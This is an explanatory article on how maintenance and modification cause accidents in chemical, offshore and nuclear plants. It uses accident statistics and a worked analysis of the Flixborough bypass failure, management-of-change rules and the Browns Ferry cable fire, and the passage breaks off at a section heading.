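# How maintenance and modification create hazards in complex, high-hazard systems

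## Why work on a dangerous system is dangerous

Chemical plants, oil platforms, nuclear power stations, railways and airliners hold enough energy or poisonous material to kill many people if their operators lose control of it. These systems last for decades, and throughout that time people have to inspect, clean, mend and alter them. Without this work they would soon become unsafe, but it also causes accidents. A welder's spark can ignite leaking gas, a mechanic can open the wrong pipe, or a fitter can leave a bolt loose so that the joint fails a week later. Safety researchers have tried to count such cases, mostly in the oil and chemical industries. Their estimates of the share of accidents involving maintenance range from a tenth to all, depending on what they count.

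### Terms

Maintenance is work meant to keep an item fit to do its job or to make it fit again. Changing the oil in a car that runs well is preventive maintenance, and mending a puncture is corrective maintenance. *A Study of Maintenance as a Cause to Incidents in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (Metcalfe, Røed and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from European and Norwegian standards, which include management actions as well as technical ones. By that definition, a fleet manager who decides that the oil change can wait another 10,000 kilometres is also doing maintenance.

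Modification is work that changes a system's design, settings or use, permanently or temporarily. Fitting a tow bar is a modification, and so is driving home on a narrow emergency spare wheel. People easily mistake a modification for maintenance. Replacing a worn tyre with an identical one is maintenance, but if the new tyre is a slightly different size, the garage has modified the car and may not know it.

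A barrier is anything that prevents an accident or limits its harm, such as a smoke alarm, a fire door or a rule against leaving a frying pan unattended. An initiating event is an upset that starts an accident unless barriers stop it, such as the oil in the pan catching fire. A latent error is a mistake that stays in the system unnoticed until other events make it matter. For example, someone takes the battery out of the smoke alarm while painting the ceiling and forgets to put it back, which has no effect until there is a fire.

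Common-cause failure is the loss of several supposedly independent parts through one cause. For example, two smoke alarms on the same mains circuit both go dead when an electrician switches that circuit off. Okoh and Haugen (2013), in *The Influence of Maintenance on Some Selected Major Accidents*, describe how high-hazard industries rely on several independent barriers, which may work on different principles (mechanical, electrical, programmable). If each of two barriers fails once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If a single mistake that disables both is also present once in 1,000 demands, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. Maintenance is a natural source of such mistakes, because the same crew, manual and spare parts may serve every barrier on a site.

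### Five ways in which work creates hazard

Okoh and Haugen sorted eight industrial disasters by how maintenance affected the safety barriers: maintenance was missing, it was done wrongly, it introduced new hazards, or it directly triggered the accident. A slightly finer division is useful for the hazards of the work itself. Work can bring in people, energy or ignition sources; take barriers out of service; disrupt a running system or its restart; leave a hidden error; or violate an assumption of the original design.

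A gas plant in normal operation has few people close to it and, if it is well designed, little that could ignite a leak. Maintenance and modification bring in both people and ignition sources. Welders bring flames, and a crew that drills into a pipe still in service (hot tapping) brings an ignition source right up to the fuel. Many of these workers are contractors. *Major accidents involving contractors* (2016), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that contract workers are generally unfamiliar with the site and may not see risks that are obvious to employees. The work can add enough risk to cancel the benefit of an improvement. Vinnem and Røed (2012), in *Analysis of causes of hydrocarbon leaks in 2008 – 2011*, a report for the Norwegian oil industry's association, considered whether operators should replace the flange connections (bolted pipe joints) on existing platforms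 with a better design. They doubted whether the better joints would make up for the risk of fitting them, because the job would need so much cutting and welding.

Much work requires removing a barrier first. The wall of a pipe is a barrier, so a mechanic who opens the pipe needs another one in its place. In October 1989 a crew at the Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, was clearing three settling legs, pipes in which plastic collects below a reactor. As Okoh and Haugen recount, the maintenance procedure did not call for a double valve or a blind flange, a solid plate bolted across the pipe. That left a single ball valve to hold back the reactor's contents. Somebody had connected the valve's air hoses wrongly, and the valve was open. Vapour escaped and exploded, killing 23 people. Barriers can also be missing where nobody is working. In December 1984 a storage tank at the chemical plant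 in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas that killed about 4,000 people. At the time, the tank's refrigeration was off, the scrubber that should have absorbed the vapour did not work, and the flare that should have burnt the remainder was out of service.

Working on a running machine is dangerous, and stopping it moves part of the danger to the restart. OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), cites a study by Blaise of 93 accidents, 76% of which came from work on a running machine or from a machine's restart. The chemical company DSM's melamine plant at Geleen in the Netherlands had to shut down regularly so that crews could clean its gas filters. Restarts took a long time, so the plant adopted a faster procedure without testing it adequately. During a restart on 1 April 2003, the procedure produced an explosive mixture of gas and air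 in an oven, and a stray spark ignited it. The oven's cover collapsed, and three workers standing on it fell in and died.

An error may take effect long after the person who made it has left. Vinnem and Røed reviewed the investigation reports on the 56 leaks of more than 0.1 kilograms of oil or gas per second from process equipment on the Norwegian continental shelf in 2008–2011, and attributed 36 of them to human intervention. Only nine of those 36 leaks began immediately. The other 27 began later, after somebody had made an error such as bolting a flange badly or leaving a valve in the wrong position. An independent check by a second person is supposed to catch such errors, but in 15 cases nobody had carried it out, and in seven the checker missed the error. The data don't show how often checking works, because they exclude errors that checkers caught before they could cause a leak.

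BP's refinery at Texas City had several of these hidden faults at once. In March 2005, a tower overfilled with flammable liquid during the start-up of a unit, and the explosion that followed killed 15 workers. The level transmitter was miscalibrated, the sight glass (a window for viewing the liquid) was dirty, and the high-level alarm failed. Okoh and Haugen trace all three faults to a deficient maintenance programme. On that reading, Texas City is a fairly pure case of common-cause failure, because the refinery lost all three ways of detecting the rising level for one underlying reason.

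Designers rely on particular temperatures, loads, materials and shapes, but do not always write down which of these matter. A worker can then make a change that looks harmless and remove something the rest of the equipment depends on. Before the October 1992 explosion at the Sodegaura refinery in Japan, workers had removed insulation from a heat exchanger that contained hydrogen. This created a temperature difference, and the inner parts deformed. Crews had also incorrectly replaced the gasket holder and a set of internal bolts. Eventually the ring that locked the cover in place broke off, hydrogen escaped and exploded, and ten people died. At Flixborough in England in 1974, where an explosion killed 28 workers, the change was a temporary bypass pipe that nobody had properly designed.

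### The statistics and their definitions

*A study of maintenance-related major accident cases in the 21st century* (Okoh and Haugen, 2014) reviewed 183 detailed investigation reports on major accidents with hydrocarbons and hazardous chemicals in the United States and Europe, covering 2000 to 2011. It linked maintenance to 80 of the accidents, or 44%. The number of maintenance-related accidents fell over the period. The sample probably leans towards large, well-known accidents, because it includes only those that were investigated in detail.

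Vinnem and Røed (2015), in *Root causes of hydrocarbon leaks on offshore petroleum installations*, avoided that problem by counting leaks, which are the most important precursor of a disaster on an oil platform and which Norwegian operators have to report. Their data included all 78 reported process leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second offshore Norway in 2008–2014. About 60% happened during manual intervention on systems that are normally pressurised, and preventive maintenance was the most common activity.

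Manual intervention is not quite the same as maintenance. Opening the wrong valve or mishandling a temporary hose counts as manual intervention whether or not anyone was repairing anything, while corrosion does not, even where a timely inspection would have found the rust. In the 2012 analysis by Vinnem and Røed, manual intervention accounts for 64% of the leaks (36 of 56), and another 11 leaks came from technical degradation such as worn seals, fatigue and corrosion. Adding all 11, on the grounds that late or missing maintenance caused them, would give 84%, which is surely too high, although a loose definition of "maintenance" would allow it.

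A much lower figure comes from workplace statistics. According to EU-OSHA's *Maintenance and Occupational Safety and Health* (2010), around 10–15% of all fatal accidents at work relate to maintenance operations. These are deaths of people at work in every kind of business, the roofer and the lift mechanic included, and most have nothing to do with explosions. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has no single category for maintenance, so the analysts used four kinds of working process, which OSHwiki lists: setting up, installing and dismantling; maintenance, repair and adjustment; cleaning of machines and work areas; and monitoring and inspection. The result moves a great deal with the choice of categories. In France 14% of fatal accidents relate to the maintenance of machines and equipment, and 44% do so once the analysts include heavy maintenance such as retrofits and improvements, much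 of which is modification. (That this matches the 44% of Okoh and Haugen is a coincidence.)

Metcalfe and colleagues show most clearly how much the result depends on the definition. All five work at Proactima, a Norwegian consultancy, and their paper builds on a project for Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority. They reread 17 public investigation reports on serious incidents in the Norwegian oil industry, nearly all from 2007 to 2021, and found that maintenance contributed to all 17, whereas the original investigators had named it as a contributing factor in 10. They also read summaries of 23 anonymous hydrocarbon leaks from 2018 to 2021 and found maintenance among the causes of 18.

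The investigators and the later readers had the same accidents in front of them. What differed was that Metcalfe and colleagues looked for faults anywhere in the management of maintenance, from the goals a company sets to the way it analyses its own records. They marked every element that had contributed, so one incident can appear in several rows:

| Element of maintenance management | Public investigations (17) | Anonymous leaks with a maintenance cause (18) |
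|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and requirements | 16 | 1 |
| Analysing the records | 9 | 1 |
| Drawing up the maintenance programme | 8 | 2 |
| Reporting on finished work | 7 | 2 |
| Planning of jobs | 6 | 6 |
| Making improvements | 6 | – |
| Maintenance execution | 2 | 13 |
| Providing resources | – | 2 |

The paper's table and results section give the counts for maintenance execution, the hands-on part, as 2 of 17 and 13 of 18. The discussion gives them as 1 and 15, with no explanation for the difference. The table's figures are the better ones to use because the results section repeats them, but the two columns differ greatly in either version. Metcalfe and colleagues suggest that leaks mostly arise from hands-on jobs, while the public investigations covered incidents of a different kind. The length of the reports may also contribute, because a reader has more chances to find a weak goal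 or requirement in a long public report than in a short anonymous summary.

The count of 17 out of 17 is weak as a measurement. The researchers judged each case by their own experience, and they state that they did not aim to quantify the contribution of maintenance. A definition that includes goals, planning, reporting and analysis would also apply to some part of almost any industrial accident. Still, the narrow definition has a drawback, which is visible elsewhere in the study. Of the eight operating companies that answered a questionnaire, five said that inadequate maintenance contributes to dangerous situations only "to a small extent", and one chose "very small". None of the eight had cause categories in its databases that covered all of maintenance. A company that files an accident under maintenance only when a mechanic's hand slipped will find few such accidents and have little reason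 to look at its planning.

Percentages of causes also overlap. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Cause Analysis Hydrocarbon Leaks 2012 - 2017* (2019) relates about 40% of leaks to design, as an immediate or an underlying cause. Other causes can still contribute to more than 60% of leaks, since a badly placed valve and a mechanic who turns it the wrong way can both contribute to the same leak. The oil and gas figures also confirm each other less than they seem to, because most come from Vinnem, Røed, Haugen and Okoh, working in various combinations and often studying the same Norwegian leaks.

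### Why a share of accidents is not a rate per job

These percentages are shares of accidents, so they don't show how likely a given job is to go wrong. Calculating that requires dividing the number of accidents by the number of jobs. The same share can reflect very different risks, depending on how much time crews spend working on the equipment. If 60% of leaks happen during work and crews are at work 2% of the time, an hour of work is more than 70 times as likely to produce a leak as an hour without it. If they are at work 30% of the time, it is three and a half times as likely.

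About 6% of workers do maintenance daily, according to EU-OSHA, and maintenance accounts for 10–15% of workplace deaths. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 6% counts people involved in maintenance, while the deaths include anyone who was cleaning, installing or inspecting something at the time. Maintenance may well be about twice as deadly as average work, but these figures do not establish that.

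Vinnem and Røed had a better denominator for the Norwegian platforms, the number of work permits that operators had issued for jobs in the process areas. The ten installations with the highest rates in 2008–2011 had between 2.5 and 10.2 leaks per 1,000 permits. This range doesn't show the average across all platforms, and the ranking is unstable. The platform with the most leaks per year ranked only eighth by leaks per permit. The platform that ranked first, with 10.2, had a single leak in four years and few permits. When Vinnem and Røed divided by the number of possible leak points instead, a third platform ranked first.

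The share of leaks from manual intervention can also stay the same while the number of such leaks falls. Norwegian platforms averaged 14 leaks a year in 2008–2011. Havtil (2026), in its yearly survey of risk in the industry, recorded five each in 2024 and 2025. If manual intervention still accounted for 60% of leaks, it would now account for three a year instead of about eight.

### Why postponing the work is no escape

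The 44% includes accidents from work that nobody did, so it doesn't support leaving equipment alone. In Okoh and Haugen's 2014 review, the most frequent cause in the active accident process was "lack of barrier maintenance", at 50%. At a plastics factory in Glasgow, nobody inspected or maintained a buried pipe for liquefied petroleum gas. The pipe corroded, and in May 2004 the escaping gas exploded, destroying the building and killing nine people.

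Pressure safety valves need regular maintenance, but the work can itself cause leaks. These valves open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and they are often the last protection against a burst. Because a valve can stick without anybody noticing, crews remove and recertify it regularly, commonly every one or two years, which requires isolating and opening the pipework. In *Maintenance of petroleum process plant systems as a source of major accidents?*, Vinnem, Haugen and Okoh (2016) report that this job alone causes about one hydrocarbon leak a year on Norwegian installations, through errors in isolation or in putting the equipment back. The 1988 disaster on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people, began with maintenance on a valve of this type.

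So how often should a crew test the valve? Okoh, Haugen and Vinnem (2016), in *Optimization of recertification intervals for PSV based on major accident risk*, treat this as a calculation and look for the interval with the lowest risk to personnel. *A Risk Aspect of Periodic Testing on Pressure Relief Valves* proposes a more detailed model, which estimates both the chance that the valve fails when needed and the frequency of leaks from the tests. The logic is visible in a much simpler version. Let T be the interval between tests in years, and let f be the yearly rate at which the valve fails unnoticed. A failure occurs on average halfway between two tests, so the valve is dead for a fraction of about f × T / 2 of the time. If dangerous pressure arises d times a year and causes harm A when the valve is dead, and if each test has a chance p of causing a leak with harm B, then

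yearly risk = (d × f × T / 2) × A + (p / T) × B

Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest at

T = √(2 × p × B / (d × f × A))

At that interval the two terms are equal. Even the best possible schedule therefore produces some leaks from testing, so a leak during maintenance does not by itself show that a plant maintains too much. A crew that makes fewer mistakes has a smaller p, which lowers the risk and justifies more frequent tests. Peter Okoh's doctoral thesis, *Maintenance Strategies for Major Accident Prevention*, states more generally that too many visits expose more people and introduce new failures, while too few allow the barriers to degrade.

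A planner who moves a valve test from one year to two can weigh the leaks avoided against the time the valve may not be working, but nobody has made that comparison when a test is late because the crew was busy. The late work still has to be done, with the same chance of error and on equipment that has had longer to wear. Havtil found that the backlog of preventive maintenance on Norway's fixed installations, in hours, nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, although the companies spent more hours on maintenance in both years than before. Several installations had fallen behind their own schedules for safety-critical equipment.

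## Flixborough, 1974: a temporary pipe that nobody designed

The bypass pipe at Flixborough shows that a modification can be neatly made, pass its leak test and run for weeks while violating an assumption of the original design. Nypro (UK) made caprolactam, the raw material of nylon 6, at a works beside the River Trent in northern Lincolnshire. One part of the works held large quantities of cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, at 155°C and 8.8 kilograms-force per square centimetre (kg/cm²), nearly nine times atmospheric pressure. Turney points out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that this temperature was about 75°C above cyclohexane's normal boiling point, so any liquid that escaped would turn to vapour at once.

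After the explosion the government appointed a Court of Inquiry, which sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses. Its report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), is the main source for what happened.

### Four days in spring

Six reactors stood in a row, each 14 inches (356 mm) lower than the one before, so that the cyclohexane ran downhill through them. Short pipes, 28 inches wide, joined them. Each pipe contained a bellows, a corrugated steel sleeve that folds and stretches as the metal heats and cools. A bellows can't hold its own ends in line, and in the original design the heavy reactors on either side held them in place.

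On the evening of 27 March 1974, cyclohexane leaked from Reactor 5. The plant manager found a crack about six feet long in its outer steel shell. Metallurgists later traced the crack to cooling water that staff had earlier sprayed on the reactor to dilute a small leak. The water contained nitrates, which had corroded the stressed steel. The next morning, the managers and engineers met and decided to remove Reactor 5, connect Reactor 4 directly to Reactor 6, and restart. Only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anybody knew why the reactor had cracked or had inspected the other five. According to the Court, nobody at the meeting saw the connection as more than a routine plumbing job.

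Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and the company had not yet replaced him. The services engineer, an electrical engineer by training, coordinated the department in the meantime. The general works manager and the managing director were chemical engineers. Nypro knew its engineering staff was weak and had told them to consult a senior engineer at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, which owned 45% of Nypro. Nobody consulted him about the bypass. He told the Court that he would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors first. That would have kept the plant shut for several days, and the Court thought, without being certain, that somebody would then have noticed at least some of the problems with the pipe.

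The widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches across. Because the two openings were at different heights, the fitters welded three lengths into a dog-leg, with a sloping piece in the middle, and bolted it between the two existing bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Somebody calculated that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size could hold the pressure, but did not check the pressure calculation for a bent one. Nobody consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly prohibited using two bellows out of line without proper support for the pipe between them. The area engineer sketched firm supports, but nobody built them, and the pipe rested on the scaffold poles used to carry its weight while the men bolted it up. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

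### The missing calculation

The pressure in the reactors pushed on both ends of the bypass, towards its middle. Each push equals the pressure times the area on which it acts. That area is the area of the bellows, not of the narrower pipe, because the liquid and gas also press on the flange where the two widths meet. Teng-yang, Sollows and Venart, in *Froude Modeling of the Flixborough "By-Pass" Pipe*, give the mean diameter of the bellows as 749 mm, or an area of about 4,400 cm². So

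thrust = 8.8 kg/cm² × 4,400 cm² ≈ 38,700 kg

The Court puts the force at some 38 tonnes. Teng-yang and colleagues give the weight of the whole assembly, including the liquid in it, as just over 1.6 tonnes, so the scaffolding was there to deal with the smallest of the forces.

In a straight pipe the two thrusts meet head-on and cancel out, leaving the pipe squeezed but with no tendency to turn. In the dog-leg they acted along lines 356 mm apart, like two hands turning a steering wheel:

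turning moment = 38 tonnes × 0.356 m ≈ 13.5 tonne-metres

This turning moment is equivalent to a 13.5-tonne weight at the end of a one-metre arm. Bellows of this type should carry no sideways force, but apart from the loose scaffolding, only the bellows could resist the moment. They had to push sideways on the pipe, down at the upper end and up at the lower. The sideways force on each is the turning moment divided by the distance between them. The Court puts this force at about 2.8 tonnes, which corresponds to a distance of about 4.8 metres.

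The turning moment also bent the pipe, most severely at the two angled welds. It tended to lift the higher end and press down the lower one. The scaffold poles could not stop the pipe from lifting because they only supported it from beneath. One witness saw it rise slightly off the poles when under pressure.

With a few minutes of arithmetic, Nypro could have found that there would be a sideways force of several tonnes on bellows designed to take none, which was reason enough not to start the plant. Nypro could not have calculated when the pipe would fail because, as the Court acknowledged, engineers in 1974 didn't know enough about how bellows behave under sideways load.

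A strength test could still have caught the error. Nypro only checked for leaks, by filling the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm². The safety valves were set to open at 11 kg/cm², so the plant could run at pressures above those at which the pipe had been tested. The Health and Safety Executive's summary, *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, lists the lack of any pressure testing among the failings, which is accurate only if the leak test is not counted as a pressure test. The British Standard required a test with water at 1.3 times the "design pressure", which would be 11.4 kg/cm² if that meant the working pressure, or 14.3 kg/cm² if it meant the safety valve setting. The Court believed that a proper test would almost certainly have broken the assembly. Its experiments support this better for the higher figure, because the five bellows that engineers later tested at room temperature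 gave way at 11.2 to 11.6 kg/cm².

### The explosion and the theories about it

The bypass ran for two months without trouble. On 29 May the operators shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere, and in the early hours of Saturday 1 June they began to warm it up again. The pressure rose unusually fast. Later that morning it reached 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before a technician released some gas, which was normal practice. At about 4.53 pm a cloud of cyclohexane vapour exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been at work on a weekday. The explosion also damaged 1,821 houses.

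Investigators found the bypass folded on the ground, with the bellows torn and both reactor openings exposed. All parties at the inquiry agreed that the main cloud came from there, but they disagreed about why the pipe gave way that afternoon, after two months of service.

The Court decided that ordinary pressure and heat had been enough to make the pipe fail. It concluded that the lower bellows "squirmed", meaning that it suddenly and permanently distorted sideways, and that the upper one followed. The moving pipe then folded at its lower weld and tore both bellows off. David Newland, an engineering professor, calculated that this might happen from about 9.3 kg/cm² upwards at 150°C, and from 9.1 at 160°C. The afternoon shift could have reached the low end of that range with the reactors hotter than in the morning, but Newland rated the probability of failure there as low. The experiments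 were also inconclusive, because a replica built on the site squirmed at 9.8 kg/cm² but held together until 14.6. Newland attributed this to the replica's softer bellows, which give way gently at a lower pressure, whereas stiffer ones resist until the pressure is high enough to wreck the pipe. The Court accepted his explanation, but said it would readily give up its own account of the failure if someone found a more probable cause.

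John Cox, Nypro's adviser at the inquiry, argued that a nearby 8-inch pipe, which had a 50-inch split, had burst first and that a small explosion of its vapour had knocked the bypass down. The Court rejected this because it required a long chain of unlikely events, including a fire that heated the steel to about 900°C within 20 minutes without anybody seeing it or the sprinklers going off. The split is more likely to be damage from the fires that followed.

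Two later theories address why the bypass held for two months before it failed. Teng-yang and colleagues built a one-sixth scale model of the bypass and ran water through it. The water rushed down the slope and piled up at the bottom, surging back and forth about three to four times a second. They estimated that the real pipe would naturally swing along its length at three to five times a second, so the surging could have made it resonate until a bellows cracked from fatigue. On this theory, the disaster could have happened at normal operating pressure. The theory is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The model's rubber sleeves did not reproduce the stiffness of the steel bellows, and the swaying of the model does not show that the real metal cracked.

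The other theory, from the industrial chemist Ralph King, is that a pocket of water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and boiled suddenly. Turney reports that experiments for HSE in 2000 produced a pressure rise of almost 4 bar in this way (one bar is about 1 kg/cm²), which would have taken the plant past its safety valve setting. Another seemingly harmless change also plays a role in this theory. During a miners' overtime ban in late 1973, Nypro had switched off the reactor stirrers to save power, seen no loss of efficiency and left them off. This theory has the best experimental support of the alternatives, but nobody can show that there was water in the reactors that afternoon, because the explosion destroyed the control room and its records. Turney doubts that anyone will now improve on the Court's conclusion. King himself thought that such a pressure rise would probably not have broken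 a well-designed plant, so even in his account the bypass made the pressure rise fatal.

### Management of change

The Court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain every modification to the same standard as the original plant. It also asked for special care with decisions normally made by someone whose post is vacant. Engineers now call a system for enforcing the first recommendation "management of change". Few people appreciated the idea in 1974, according to Mundy's *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (2024). The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made it a legal requirement in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), at 29 CFR 1910.119(l).

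The rule applies to any change in process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, and to changes in facilities that affect a covered process. DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), from a US Energy Department handbook, reproduces this wording, including the one exemption, for "replacements in kind". The official online text of the regulations, the eCFR, defines such a replacement as one that "satisfies the design specification". A new bellows of the same model is a replacement in kind. A bent pipe in place of a reactor is a change, and so is leaving the stirrers off. For a change, the employer has to go through the following steps:

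1. Set out the technical basis: what the change is for and why it should work. At Flixborough this would have required a drawing and the calculation above.
2. Consider the effect on safety and health. Nypro checked flow and pressure and went no further.
3. Work out which operating procedures have to change. The start-up routine let the pressure rise above its normal level, which had been safe with six reactors and was no longer safe with the dog-leg.
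4. State how long the change will last. Temporary changes go through the same review as permanent ones, and a time limit stops them from becoming permanent by neglect. On 28 March nobody could have given a sound date for the return of Reactor 5, because nobody knew why it had cracked.
5. Obtain authorisation. The employer's own procedure determines who has to approve the change. A procedure that required the works engineer's signature would have stopped the job at Nypro, or at least forced a telephone call.
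6. Inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose jobs the change affects, before the start-up.
7. Update the documents, both the operating procedures and the technical information about the process.

A separate paragraph of the rule requires a safety review before start-up if the modification is large enough to change the technical information. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, that the procedures are in place, that the workers have been trained and that the change went through the steps above. The fitters at Flixborough had worked accurately and welded well, so a reviewer would have needed to ask for the design, not just inspect the workmanship, to discover that there was none.

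The rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities but does not mention changes of staff, so a company could conclude that it does not apply to a resignation. At Flixborough, the works engineer's departure left the plant without anybody who could see the problem. Turney notes that, under industry guidance, companies should now examine organisational changes as thoroughly as mechanical ones.

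### A HAZOP of the bypass

OSHA's section on change leaves open which method to use for the second step. One common choice, which HSE lists in connection with Flixborough, is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of people with different jobs uses the drawings to divide the plant into small sections. They state what each section should do, then combine guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as") with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature to describe deviations. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what it would lead to, and whether the existing protection is good enough. If it isn't, they assign somebody to deal with the problem.

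The intention for the bypass is to carry cyclohexane from Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 at 8.8 kg/cm² and 155°C. Part of a study might have looked like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Effect on the bypass | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pressure | Warm-up with too much nitrogen in the system | Thrust rises to about 48 tonnes at 11 kg/cm², and the bellows may squirm | Safety valves, which open only at 11 kg/cm²; leak test only to 9 |
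| More temperature | Reactors still heating up; insulation on the new pipe | Bellows give way at a lower pressure; pipe loses contact with its scaffolding as the reactors expand | None for the bellows |
| More vibration | Liquid surging at the foot of the slope | Fatigue crack in a bellows | None |
| Water as well as cyclohexane | Water settling out while the stirrers are off | Sudden boiling and a jump in pressure | Safety valves, as above |

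A HAZOP can only identify hazards that its members know enough to recognise. The first row would have been enough to stop the start-up, but only if the team had included a mechanical engineer to ask what 11 kg/cm² does to a bent pipe between two bellows. A team of chemical engineers might well have written "safety valves open at 11" and moved on, because that was a good answer for every other part of the plant. The last two rows rely on hindsight, since King proposed the water theory after the disaster and the vibration experiments came decades later.

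### Changes that skip the review, and reviews that miss the hazard

Management of change depends on somebody recognising a change. The usual complaint is that people classify changes as replacements or don't see them as changes, and that when they do fill in the form, they approve it as a formality. OSHA's definition of a replacement makes the first mistake easy, because a part can "satisfy the design specification" while differing in ways the specification doesn't mention. If the specification gives a pipe's width and pressure rating but not that it must be straight, a dog-leg could pass.

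In a 2001 bulletin on management of change, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, discussed a fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. A storm had cut the power while a large drum was filling with hot oil, and the crew could not cool it in the usual way. They let it stand, judged that it had cooled enough and opened it. Hot oil poured out and caught fire, and six workers died. No equipment had changed, so it was easy to overlook that the improvised cooling was a change of procedure. The Board urged companies to extend their management-of-change reviews to abnormal situations like this.

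Williams did review the change it made at its olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. In 2001 it added valves to a pair of heat exchangers so that one could run while the other was kept as a spare. The reviewers missed that closing these valves also cut the spare off from the relief valve that protected it against overpressure. In June 2013 the spare contained liquid propane when workers let heat into it. It burst, killing two of them. The Board's 2016 report on the accident criticised both the change review and the review before start-up.

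Accident reports alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate per change. If a company tells its staff to treat every doubtful replacement as a change, fewer changes will escape review, but reviewers will have far more forms and less time for each. A sensible compromise is for somebody who understands the equipment to screen each change quickly, with a full study only where pressure, loads, materials or relief paths might be different. This relies heavily on one person's judgement, and the Flixborough accident followed a modification made while that person's post was vacant.

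The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own accident-prevention rules, the Risk Management Program, which protect the public around a plant and contain nearly the same steps for managing change as OSHA's rules. The EPA strengthened its rules in 2024, partly by requiring outside audits at plants that had already had an accident. In 2026 it proposed to cut them back, but companies' duties will not change unless the agency adopts the proposal as a final rule. OSHA's requirements rest on a different statute, so a cut to the EPA's rules would not remove them.

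## Fires during work: Browns Ferry, 1975, and the USS Bonhomme Richard, 2020

Fire broke out at Browns Ferry and on the USS Bonhomme Richard while work was still under way, whereas Nypro's bypass failed two months after the fitters had finished it. People had opened walls, brought in flammable material and switched off pumps and alarms, so there was little to stop a small fire from spreading.

### A candle in a nuclear power station

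Browns Ferry is a nuclear power station near Decatur, Alabama, owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. At noon on 22 March 1975, electricians were sealing air leaks in a wall while the plant's two working reactors ran at full power, according to CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear energy. The wall separated the cable spreading room, where cables from the control room fan out to the rest of the plant, from the Unit 1 reactor building. Ventilation kept the pressure in the reactor building slightly lower, so that air would leak in rather than radioactive material out.

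A design modification required extra cables through the wall, and workers had broken an existing seal to install them. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes the opening as four feet (1.2 metres) square, with a 5-by-18-inch sleeve inside it. The design called for polyurethane foam with a fire-retardant coating, but the coating was missing. The workers held a candle near the sleeve to see whether moving air would bend the flame. They found a strong draught and pushed in a sheet of foam to reduce it.

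The foam caught fire. *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975), a bulletin the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to reactor owners 12 days later, describes how the draught carried the fire through the opening into the reactor building. The workers fought it on their own side, where it never spread more than a few feet, and apparently did not realise that it was also burning on the other side. By the time anybody did, it had damaged cables that controlled both reactors.

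### How one fire disabled the emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If the water over the fuel boils away, the fuel overheats and melts. Unit 1 therefore had several emergency systems for pumping in water, some for high pressure and some for low. Their pumps were separate machines, but all of them depended on electric power and control signals carried by cables that a single fire could reach. The fire disabled the pumps by damaging these cables, though it never came near the pumps themselves.

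NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, a file from a study of events that could have led to severe accidents, gives the sequence at Unit 1:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12.20 pm | The fire starts |
| About 12.40 pm | Controls and instruments behave strangely, especially those for emergency cooling |
| 12.51 pm | An operator shuts the reactor down |
| 12.54 pm | Electrical boards that supply the cooling systems fail |
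| About 1 pm | The valves on the main steam lines close |
| 1.20 pm | Operators open relief valves to lower the pressure |
| 6 pm | The relief valves close again |
| 9.50 pm | Operators regain control of the relief valves |

The steam line valves caused much of the harm. Their designers had made them close when they lost their control signal, which is the safe response if the danger is steam escaping from the building. During the fire, the closed valves trapped steam in the reactor and cut off the steam that drove the feedwater pumps, the last large source of high-pressure water.

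The operators still had low-pressure pumps in the non-emergency part of the plant, but these could push water into the reactor only if the pressure inside was low enough. To lower it, the operators opened the relief valves from the control room and let steam out into a large pool of water. A condensate booster pump could deliver enough water once the pressure was below about 2.4 megapascals, or 24 times atmospheric pressure. The water level had meanwhile dropped from its normal 5.08 metres above the fuel, but it never fell below 1.22 metres.

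At 6 pm the relief valves lost the compressed air that operated them and closed. The pressure rose, and the booster pump could no longer supply the reactor. For nearly four hours the only pumps that could were those that normally serve the control rod drives. The operators then regained control of the valves and lowered the pressure again. The file gives two different times for the return of normal shutdown cooling, 4.30 and 9.10 the next morning.

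Unit 2 lost many of its emergency systems but was easier to handle. A steam-driven pump supplied the reactor with water for the first hour. The operators then lowered the pressure and switched to normal shutdown cooling.

Accounts of how close Unit 1 came to disaster differ in emphasis but are compatible. A 1976 article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reproduced in the NRC file, argued that the reactor had adequate water throughout and that the operators had further options. They could have borrowed a pump from Unit 2, revived another cooling system by fitting a short piece of pipe stored nearby, or, as a last resort, pumped in river water. An NRC history of the fire instead credits the operators' creativity with preventing damage to the reactor. Several of the spare options required people to set valves by hand or fit parts while the plant was on fire, so they offered much weaker protection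 than emergency systems that start automatically.

### Why the water came late

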